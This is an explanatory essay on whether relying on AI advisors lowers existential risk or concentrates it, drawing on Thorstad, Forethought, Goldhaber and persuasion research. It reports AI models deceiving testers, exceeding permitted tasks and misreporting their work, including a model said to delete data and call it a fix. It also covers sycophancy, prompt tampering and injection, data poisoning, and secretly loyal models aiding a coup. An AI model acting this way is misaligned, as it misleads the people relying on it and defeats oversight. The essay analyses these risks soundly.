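# Does reliance on AI advisors reduce existential risk or concentrate it?

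## The claim that AI advice moves existential risk rather than removing it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Familiar examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems beyond human control. Some people who study these dangers think AI advisors could help reduce them. An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts, analysis or recommendations people use to make decisions, whether or not the system can also act. A government might ask one which kinds of laboratory accident to prepare for, or whether a rival is likely to keep a treaty. But relying on such advice for matters of survival creates a new risk, because the advisor may be wrong or dishonest, it may pursue aims that nobody intended, or a company or state may secretly control what it recommends. It is therefore an open question whether reliance on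 AI advisors reduces existential risk overall or concentrates it in a single point of failure.

### Power, wisdom and the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) cites several high estimates of existential risk. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees puts the chance of civilizational collapse at 50 per cent, though collapse is a milder event because civilization might recover. These estimates are informed judgements, not measured frequencies.

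Such figures can be expressed as a hazard rate, which is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period, here a century, if humanity has survived until then. Ord thinks humans create most of the present hazard. He puts the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad (2022) cites this figure alongside the one in six in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his paper.

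In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) described the present as the first time a species on Earth has become able to wipe itself out. He thought of the critical period as a few centuries in a planetary history of 4.5 billion years. He imagined that civilizations on many worlds discover science, gain the power to alter their planets, and then either limit what they may do and survive, or perish. The time of perils hypothesis takes its name from his term for this period. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

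Sagan thought existential risk would fall if humanity became wiser. Humanity, he wrote, has become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a line Ord quotes with approval. On this view, the danger arises because technology increases our capacity to destroy faster than we learn to handle it with restraint. If wisdom catches up, the danger passes, and humanity can keep the technology. To describe what catching up might look like, Ord treats humanity as a single agent still in its youth, one that could acquire civilizational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if the average person becomes no more prudent or patient than now.

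Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord say little about what becoming wise consists of, why anyone should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom, or how that increase would quickly lower the hazard rate by orders of magnitude. A slower or smaller drop would not be enough, because even a modest risk, repeated every century, is likely to end in catastrophe eventually. The pessimist's own reasoning also seems to support the opposite conclusion. If risk is high because technology has become powerful, and technology keeps becoming more powerful, the natural forecast is that risk will rise.

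Thorstad then considers particular virtues, starting with unity. China and India each hold more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so merging everyone into one actor would multiply the number of people either government looks after by less than seven. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to twenty, which is what a country with 5 per cent would see, and concludes that the merged government would have at most twenty times the reason to care about existential risk. He grants that this is worth having but says the pessimist needs far more. He argues that patience would help little more than unity. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments more patient, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

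The arithmetic about unity is not decisive, because it measures only how much more a united humanity would care about catastrophe. Unity could also matter in other ways. Some dangers exist because there are rivals, and a united humanity would have no one to deter with a nuclear arsenal. Ending the rivalry might cut the risk of nuclear war by much more than a factor of twenty, or it might bring on civil war or a tyranny that nobody can remove. Thorstad's request for details still stands, because anyone who appeals to unity has to explain which of these outcomes to expect, and counting constituents can't settle that.

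Readers also pressed Thorstad on where the burden of proof lies. In the discussion under the forum version of his paper, one argued that a steep fall in risk should not seem fantastic, because engineers routinely cut failure rates by enormous factors, for example in aircraft and computers. Another pointed out that existential risk must have been low for most of human history, or humans would not be here, and that a rise followed by a fall is no stranger than a rise that lasts for ever. Someone replied that a steady upward trend would favour the lasting rise, as would rare, sudden changes. Thorstad replied to the engineering point that a fast and sustained fall in risk is possible, but that people who predict one need to think carefully about why it would happen. That seems right, because general expectations about how risk changes over time are weak evidence when particular technologies drive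 the changes.

In a footnote, Thorstad declines to address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the argument raises too many difficult questions for one paper. In his summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he likewise judges only the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" to be too weak. His objection therefore does not rule out AI advice. Advice is a milder idea than control by a single entity because people still make the decisions. It is also closer to what Sagan wanted, a source of wisdom that might grow as fast as power does.

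### AI advice as the missing mechanism

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published one such proposal in 2025. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, sorts the promising tools into three groups. Epistemic tools help people foresee events and reason about them, and include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and AI systems that help with hard philosophical questions. Coordination tools help parties who would all gain from an agreement to reach one and keep it. An automated negotiator could work with information that each side wants to keep from the other, and both sides might admit an AI arms inspector more readily than a human one if they could rely on it not to leak what it saw. Risk-targeted tools deal with a specific danger, such as software that stops malicious customers from having pandemic-capable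 viruses synthesized, or AI systems that carry out research on AI safety. The groups follow the order in which people deal with any danger, first identifying it and finding a strategy, then agreeing on the strategy, and then carrying it out.

Some of these tools do more than advise. A system with the power to enforce a treaty, for example, acts on its own. But a forecasting tool only advises, and so does a system that flags a suspicious order and leaves the decision to a biosecurity officer.

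Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that getting such tools a few months earlier during rapid AI progress could mean that a defence arrives before the danger it is meant to meet, instead of after it. They do not claim that anyone could bring the tools forward by decades, since the market will produce many of them anyway. They would like perhaps 30 per cent of the people in the existential risk field to make this work a focus now.

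A later series, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), makes the products more concrete. Its part on tools for strategic awareness, *Design sketches* (2026), describes a service that works like a web search and returns probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters. Another service would let people explore the likely results of a decision before making it.

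This partly answers Thorstad. It specifies what "wisdom" would consist of, namely accurate forecasts and agreements that hold, and gives a reason to expect wisdom to increase rapidly, since AI capabilities are increasing rapidly. But Forethought does not estimate how far the hazard rate would fall, and it concedes that the challenges might prove insurmountable even in its more sensible world. It also warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or to fix humanity's choices before it is wise enough to make them.

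In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber makes a bolder claim about a single danger. He worries about an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capabilities that might begin once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. He argues that AI advisors would counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it is a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around the advice, provided three conditions hold. First, people turn to the advisors and trust them. Second, the advisors deserve that trust because they consistently use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. Third, different advisors and the people who use them have enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber does not want anyone to build advisors that campaign against superintelligence, because people would have no reason to trust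 a system whose answer somebody had written in advance.

The common ground turns private advice into joint action. In one of his scenarios, everybody in the world has a truthful advisor. Each person learns that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably leave them worse off, and can infer that everyone else, with an equally good advisor, has learned the same. A supermajority learns that it is a supermajority, and this halts the race. In the other scenario, the users are governments that understand their own position and know their rivals are getting similar strategic advice. They are therefore less likely to stumble into sabotage or attack, and they find arrangements that each side can verify.

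How well this would work depends on what stops people from cooperating now. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each party does best by cooperating if the others do too, and holds back only because it doubts they will. Advice that all parties share and trust can remove that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, and an honest advisor would have to say so. A better forecast cannot change those incentives, though inspections and penalties can. Goldhaber warns in his follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, that a stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma if some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead.

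Goldhaber raises many of the objections himself. Advisors might flatter their users and entrench what they already believe. AI companies have a motive to steer the advice away from catastrophic risk. Many groups will claim to offer truthful AI, and the public may be unable to tell which ones do. Trustworthy advisors may also take longer to build than merely clever ones. A commenter on Goldhaber's follow-up made that worry more specific, arguing that AI systems excel where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy, which advice about survival would often have to draw on. Goldhaber also fears that human decision makers will gradually lose their power. Finally, he assumes that the advisors will produce good answers, but admits that those answers may be too hard to validate. This last doubt seems the most damaging, because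 his whole argument is about justified trust, and people who cannot validate the advice cannot tell whether their trust is justified.

### The relocation claim

In his follow-up, Goldhaber compares humanity to a ship on a river full of rocks, with a waterfall ahead and AI systems as the navigation equipment. He points out that everything then depends on those systems reasoning soundly. More generally, the relocation claim is that relying on AI advice makes a civilization's safety depend on the trustworthiness of its AI advisors. The argument for this claim has three premises and a conclusion.

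1. Good AI advice lowers other existential risks.
2. People get this benefit only if they act on advice that they cannot fully check.
3. When people act on advice that they cannot fully check, a failure of the advisor can cause a catastrophe or permit one.
4. So the safety of a civilization that gets the benefit of AI advice depends on the trustworthiness of its AI advisors.

That good advice lowers other risks is plausible. Forethought and Goldhaber both build on it, though neither offers a measurement.

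The premise that people can't check the advice is easier to dispute. If they could check every recommendation, a bad advisor would do little more than waste their time. Many answers are easier to check than to find. Chemists can test a proposed antidote, and diplomats can read a draft treaty line by line. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* helps to show where checking becomes difficult. A forecasting tool can build up a record that anyone can score, but a very long-range forecast has a right answer that nobody can learn in time. In conceptual work, it is hard even to say what would make an answer right, and people tend to mistake a satisfying answer for a true one. A single piece of advice about survival can combine all of these. A warning about a new virus might rest on laboratory facts that a specialist could confirm, a guess about what terrorists will want in thirty years, and a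 view about how much liberty is worth giving up for safety. The premise therefore holds for only some parts of such advice, and the larger those parts are, the stronger the claim that AI advice moves risk rather than removing it.

An AI advisor causes a catastrophe when people do something disastrous on its recommendation. For example, it might mistake a missile test for an attack and urge them to retaliate. An advisor permits a catastrophe when it misses or conceals a danger and nobody else is looking. If people have kept their old defences, the advisor's silence leaves them about as safe as they were before they had it. Silence does extra harm only where people have let a defence lapse because they were counting on the advisor to warn them. Forethought's own worries give reason to take this possibility seriously, since it fears both tools that steer beliefs away from the truth undetected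 and misplaced trust that sustains itself.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a civilization can come to depend on its AI advisors without depending on them alone, and it may have been in greater danger before. Similarly, someone who flies instead of driving depends for their safety on a pilot whose decisions they cannot check. They also depend on the engines and the weather, but they are usually safer than if they had driven.

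### Less risk, concentrated risk and the end of the perils

Three conclusions about AI advice are easily confused: that total existential risk falls, that risk becomes concentrated in one place, and that the time of perils ends. They can be distinguished by splitting the hazard rate into two parts. The residual hazard is the part of the original hazard rate that remains even when the advice is good. The advisor hazard is the risk of AI advisors failing or misleading those who rely on them. Total risk falls if the advisor hazard is smaller than the reduction in the original hazard from good advice. Risk becomes concentrated if the advisor hazard makes up most of the new total and the civilization relies on a single advisor. The time of perils ends only if the sum of the two hazards becomes very low and stays that way.

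Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilization faces a 10 per cent chance per century of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens. It adopts an AI advisor that reviews orders for synthetic DNA, watches for unusual outbreaks and tells health ministries when to act, much like the screening and surveillance tools Forethought describes. Good advice cuts the original risk to 1 per cent. But the ministries have closed their older surveillance programmes, and there is now a 2 per cent chance per century of a catastrophe because the advisor misses a lethal design or someone who controls it gets one through. The total risk is about 3 per cent. It has fallen by more than two thirds, but roughly two thirds of what remains comes from the failure or misuse of one system. Even at 3 per cent a century, the civilization's chance of surviving drops below one half after twenty-three centuries,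 counting only the risk from pathogens.

If the advisor hazard were 12 per cent, the civilization would have both concentrated and increased its risk. If the advisor hazard and the residual hazard were each one in a million, the danger from pathogens would be over for most practical purposes, even though the civilization still relied on the same single advisor. The relocation claim can be true in all these cases, so it does not by itself show whether relying on the advisor is worthwhile.

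## What makes an AI advisor trustworthy

The size of the advisor hazard depends on how far people can trust the advisor. A trustworthy advisor meets four conditions. It is competent, meaning its judgements are usually right and it is no more confident than its record warrants. It is honest, meaning it reports what its analysis found, including doubts, and does not try to create false impressions. It is aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. It is also free from capture, meaning its output is not controlled by a party whose interests differ from those of the people it advises.

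### Four ways to fail

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI advisor whether to close the country's airports because of a new strain of influenza.

The advisor might be wrong. Most of its data come from countries that test few patients, so it underestimates how fast the virus spreads and recommends keeping the airports open. It reports its estimate faithfully, it serves the ministry's aim, and nobody has interfered with it. Officials who look for signs of deceit will find none, which may make them more confident in its mistaken advice.

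An honest advisor can also serve the wrong aim. Perhaps its developers trained it to minimize deaths from infectious disease, because those deaths are easy to count. The ministry also cares about cancer patients who miss their treatment and about people who lose their jobs. The advisor forecasts the epidemic correctly and recommends closing the borders for two years. Nobody thinks to ask the advisor about its aim, which it would state truthfully.

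An advisor could forecast correctly, share a ministry's aim of containing a virus, and still lie. For example, it might predict that the true death toll would make ministers panic, and so report half the number. If being told the truth is one of the ministers' aims, such a system is not aligned with them. But a system could pursue every outcome its users care about and still deceive them while doing so.

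In the last case, the company that owns the advisor also sells an antiviral drug. It has instructed the system to search drug trials thoroughly but research on ventilation only briefly. Every sentence in the report may be true, and the system does exactly what its developer intended. Alignment normally covers the aims of both developers and users, but here their aims differ. An advisor can therefore be perfectly aligned with its owner and still be useless or even harmful to the people who rely on it.

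Evidence that an AI advisor meets one condition for trustworthiness is often no evidence that it meets another. A ministry can learn from a long run of accurate forecasts that its advisor forecasts well, but not who can change the advisor's instructions.

### When training rewards persuasion

The way developers train AI systems causes some failures of both competence and honesty. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through a stage called reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them with a mixture of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

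Training a model on a judge's choices works well if the judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge compares pairs of answers, one true and one false, and can check nine in ten pairs in chemistry but only one in ten in long-range politics. When the judge can't check a pair, they pick the more convincing answer. If the model learns to write falsehoods that always sound more convincing than the truth, the true answer still wins 90 per cent of the time in chemistry, so training favours accuracy, but it wins only 10 per cent of the time in politics, where training favours convincing falsehoods.

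Forethought calls a tool epistemically misaligned if it steers its users' beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. It traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The danger is greatest for philosophical questions, where some wrong answers could have enormous consequences. Forethought gives the example of a civilization that hands the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreats digital minds that are. Using AI systems as judges may not solve the problem, since a subtle error in the first judge could grow as later systems learn from it.

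Epistemic misalignment can arise even when the developers want true answers, the judges try to pick them, and the model has no hidden plan. This makes it hard to classify under the four conditions, because it looks like incompetence to the user and like misalignment to the developer, who wanted true answers but got persuasive ones.

A mild and well-documented related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to seek approval by flattering people or agreeing with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the answers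 "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's own account fits the diagnosis. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

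The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the flattery because it relied on users' approval, as the thumbs-up button did, and people who enjoy flattery will enjoy it in a trial too. A few experts felt uneasy first, and a weekend of public use then exposed the problem. People can spot flattery fairly easily once enough of them compare notes, but they could not so easily spot a forecast about the next thirty years that was slightly too comforting.

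Reducing flattery does not guarantee better advice. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation shows more factual errors than in the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than in the model it offered in August. The score on the harder version of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. The news site Mixed noted that OpenAI had published no comparative results on flattery, so there is better evidence for the loss of accuracy than for the gain in candour. Still, a developer trying to improve one condition can damage another.

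### Misleading people to gain power

An advisor might also mislead people to gain more control. Forethought treats this as a separate danger, since a tool can be systematically misleading without seeking power. A misaligned system that seeks power could lie in ways that weaken the people it advises, and only on questions where nobody can check its answers.

A sycophantic advisor might assure each of two rival governments that its own plan is sound. A power-seeking advisor would have reason to recommend whatever put more of both countries' weapons under its control, and to be accurate about everything else so that both governments kept listening. Its errors would be rare but would come where they did the most damage. Average accuracy would therefore be a poor measure of the hazard it creates, though it is a fairly good measure for an advisor that just makes mistakes.

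Recent evidence of deception by AI systems is less dramatic than this. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work.

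Gizmodo's Mike Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, thinks the model mostly made a mess of things and had not developed a new tendency to go rogue, which seems reasonable. A system that claims to have finished an unfinished job is dishonest but not necessarily power-seeking. It may have learned that reports of success earn high ratings. OpenAI has not established the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate it, keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This could work if the judges in that training can verify what the model did. Otherwise, they may reward reports that merely look honest.

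Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published six other cases of misbehaviour by its models, including one in which a model made up a citation. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company also adopted a framework for publishing such cases quickly, even before it has explained or fixed them. A false citation does little harm if the reader looks it up, but someone who checks only some of the four hundred references in a briefing on pandemic policy could miss it.

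### Capture and hidden loyalty

An AI advisor can be captured even if the model has no faults. An owner can bias the advice towards its own products or politics, a government can order the owner to bias it, and an intruder can bias it without the owner's knowledge. The simplest method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question.

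On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, another user asked how often HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant. When someone asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

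xAI gave a different account. It said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got round the review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI promised additional checks. It was the second time in a few months that the company had blamed an unauthorized change, The Decoder (2025) notes, and xAI has since published Grok's system prompts. Musk himself had earlier accused South African leaders of pushing for the genocide of white people, so the change agreed with its owner's stated views, but that does not show who made it.

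Whoever changed Grok's prompt needed no access to its training and no great skill. The change was clumsy, and users noticed within hours because Grok brought up South African politics when they asked about baseball. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South African politics would have attracted much less attention. Publishing the prompt makes such tampering easier to detect, if the published text is the one the system uses.

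An attacker may not need access to the prompt. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026), a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two other methods. An attacker can plant misleading data in the document collections that a model searches, or hide instructions in a web page or file that the model reads and follows while looking for information. For example, a hostile state that wanted the health ministry to keep its airports open could publish a forged study and wait for the advisor to find it.

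The deepest form of capture is a hidden loyalty built in during training. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, compares an AI system with a secret loyalty to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

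In their scenario, AI systems do most of the work of developing new AI systems, and they obey the chief executive. The executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually governments and armies adopt systems with a loyalty that no other human knows about. They worry mainly about a coup by military robots, but they also point out that such systems could help the executive fully while underperforming for everyone else, and could give his opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions.

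An AI advisor loyal to the head of an AI company could do harm without commanding an army of robots. If a government asked whether that company had become too powerful, the advisor could give a bad answer, even if it answered every other question well, and the government would miss a warning it needed.

Davidson and his co-authors concede that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and it took a lot of technical work. Davidson and his co-authors expect both obstacles to shrink. More capable systems could conceal a loyalty better, and an executive who can assign the work to obedient AI systems does not have to recruit human accomplices. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors may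 have weaker AI systems than the company they inspect, or too little access to the model and its training data. The likelihood of a hidden loyalty therefore depends heavily on how far one company gets ahead of everyone else and how many people still help build its models.

Better alignment techniques do not remove the danger that AI advisors will be made to serve one person. Developers who learn to make AI systems pursue exactly the aims they choose can choose that aim too. Solving the technical problem of alignment would reduce the risk from power-seeking advisors, but it might also make advisors under one person's control more reliable at carrying out that person's wishes.

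A dispute from late November 2026 suggests how hard it may be to prove a hidden agenda or to rule one out. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that developers accused Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of quietly sabotaging their work on machine learning, which Anthropic denies. The founder of Keeper, a matchmaking company, published a timeline in which Claude agrees to keep all of members' stated preferences about looks, then deletes those about skin tone and reports the deletion as a fix. He found this by asking a rival model from Google to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. His evidence is also one party's account of its own records. Even if it is accurate, it may only show that a helper program applied a rule against discrimination where its users did not want one, which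 would give Keeper good reason to complain but would not amount to a plot by Anthropic.

### Would people notice bad advice?

The best evidence on whether people can recognize bad advice comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

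The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many came back for a second round after practising against the AI system that had beaten them. The top performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
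|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

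The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

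The most worrying result for anyone who relies on AI advice is that participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. If the people who rate answers during training are no better at noticing inaccuracy, they will reward large numbers of plausible claims, which is how epistemic misalignment would begin.

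There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a government. The participants were paid volunteers in an online survey, talking to strangers about issues in which they had little at stake. A ministry has specialists, can take weeks over a decision and can look things up. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a well-designed advisor would not set out to do. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI systems nor the humans had a lasting effect on donations.

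But some decisions about survival must be made before an impression can fade. A president whose advisor urges a response to an apparent missile launch may have only fourteen minutes to decide. The results also undermine the common reassurance that people would sense it if an advisor were misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on whoever builds and deploys the systems. That makes capture more dangerous, because the people best placed to keep an advisor accurate could also most easily bias it.

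### Google DeepMind's criteria for trust

Marchal and colleagues propose criteria that builders could aim for in AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant supervision and shape what others believe. They argue that such a system deserves trust if it shows competence, falsifiability and the intellectual virtues of a good human expert. They add that it should be aligned with people's goals as seekers of knowledge.

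A competent system, in their sense, should get answers right and be able to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which they say current models often confuse. It should be able to explain why experts disagree, and recognize when a few loud dissenters face a firm consensus. It must also keep up with events. For example, if it learns there is a new pope, it should revise what it says about the likely views of the Catholic Church.

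The virtues of a trustworthy AI advisor include truthfulness, candour about the limits of its knowledge and willingness to revise its beliefs. Marchal and colleagues define these virtues by behaviour, so a system that reliably acts honestly counts as honest, whatever happens inside it. This avoids an argument about machine minds, but it makes the definition depend on whether the behaviour is reliable. A power-seeking advisor that behaves well until the stakes are high would appear reliable to anyone observing it before then. Whether testing can expose such a system is a separate question.

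Falsifiability concerns whether others can discover that the four conditions have failed, so it has no counterpart among them. The advisor should set out its evidence, explain how much weight it gave to conflicting findings, and state what would invalidate its conclusion. In the influenza case, it might state that its advice to keep the airports open depends on each patient infecting fewer than two others. A doctor who sees patients infecting five would then know that the advice was out of date.

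A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step reasoning current models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer they had already reached. They also cite research in which people trusted a system too much simply because it gave an explanation. Once AI systems know more than human experts in some field, evaluators would have to judge the reasoning process by its plausibility, testability and internal consistency. Testability is a real safeguard, but plausibility is a much weaker one, given how poorly Hackenburg's participants told true claims from false ones.

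Aligning an AI advisor with people's goals as seekers of knowledge is hard to define. Someone may want a quick answer now but also want to understand the subject in the long run, and an advisor that provides the quick answer can hinder that understanding. Societies disagree even more, for example about how far free speech should extend. The paper suggests that, at a minimum, AI knowledge systems should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not owned by a single entity.

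The main responses to capture are that last requirement and proposals for technical records. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to carry verifiable credentials that identify their owner, model version and main training data. They also want signed records of where information came from and who authorized it. Such records would help the ministry trace a forged study, and a similar record of instructions could have alerted Grok's users to a changed prompt. These records and credentials would do little against an owner who trains a secret loyalty into a system and doesn't record it.

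## When relying on an advisor becomes depending on it

An untrustworthy advisor does little harm to people who can ignore it, so the advisor hazard also depends on how people use the advice. A health minister consults an AI advisor if she reads its forecast, considers its reasons and makes up her own mind. She defers to it if she adopts its judgement because it came from the advisor, without checking the reasons. She depends on it if she can no longer stop relying on it without unacceptable consequences.

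A tourist who follows a guide around Cairo defers to the guide but doesn't depend on him, because the tourist could buy a map instead. A ministry that checks every forecast isn't deferring to its advisor, but it might still be unable to give the advisor up, because the company that owns the advisor also runs the only laboratories that collect the data.

To test for dependence, we can ask how much people would lose by stopping and whether they could still decide competently without the advisor. The second question reveals harms that appear only later. A ministry that cancels its contract in a quiet year saves money, but if its staff have forgotten how to estimate an infection rate, it will be less able to respond to the next epidemic. The answers can also differ between one user and a whole society. A hospital whose advisor fails can send difficult cases to specialists elsewhere, but only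 if other hospitals still employ specialists.

### Why it can be rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, although he had no evidence for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for almost any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability to follow the case for relativity. Yet he had good reason to think that physicists had good reasons, and he held that this was enough to make his belief rational.

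Experts defer to each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig says a layperson can raise an objection, but only the experts can judge whether it is a good one. He thinks a layperson may still refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, he says, the layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing without a rational basis. He adds that bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will expose a biased colleague.

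On this last point, AI advice could differ most from the cases Hardwig had in mind. If an AI system reasons in ways that no human specialist can follow, everyone is a layperson. People could still suspect the system of bias, but no human colleague could confirm it.

### Choosing an advisor to believe

Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig made trust in experts sound blind. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what qualified judges think of them. Goldman was writing about people, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is an AI system.

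Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because it rests on claims that only specialists can assess. But they can watch experts debate, and an expert who answers every criticism probably knows more than one who answers none. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. AI systems reply this way whether or not they are right, and participants in Hackenburg's experiments were very bad at telling which persuaders were making things up. An AI's performance in debate is therefore close to worthless as evidence for its advice, except where users can check particular claims for themselves.

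The number of experts who agree matters only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert would call a new virus natural in 80 per cent of cases where it is natural, and in 20 per cent of cases where it escaped from a laboratory. If both origins seemed equally likely beforehand, the expert's verdict of "natural" raises the probability of a natural origin from 50 to 80 per cent. A second, equally reliable expert who independently reaches the same verdict raises it to about 94 per cent, but one who only repeats the first expert's verdict leaves it at 80 per cent.

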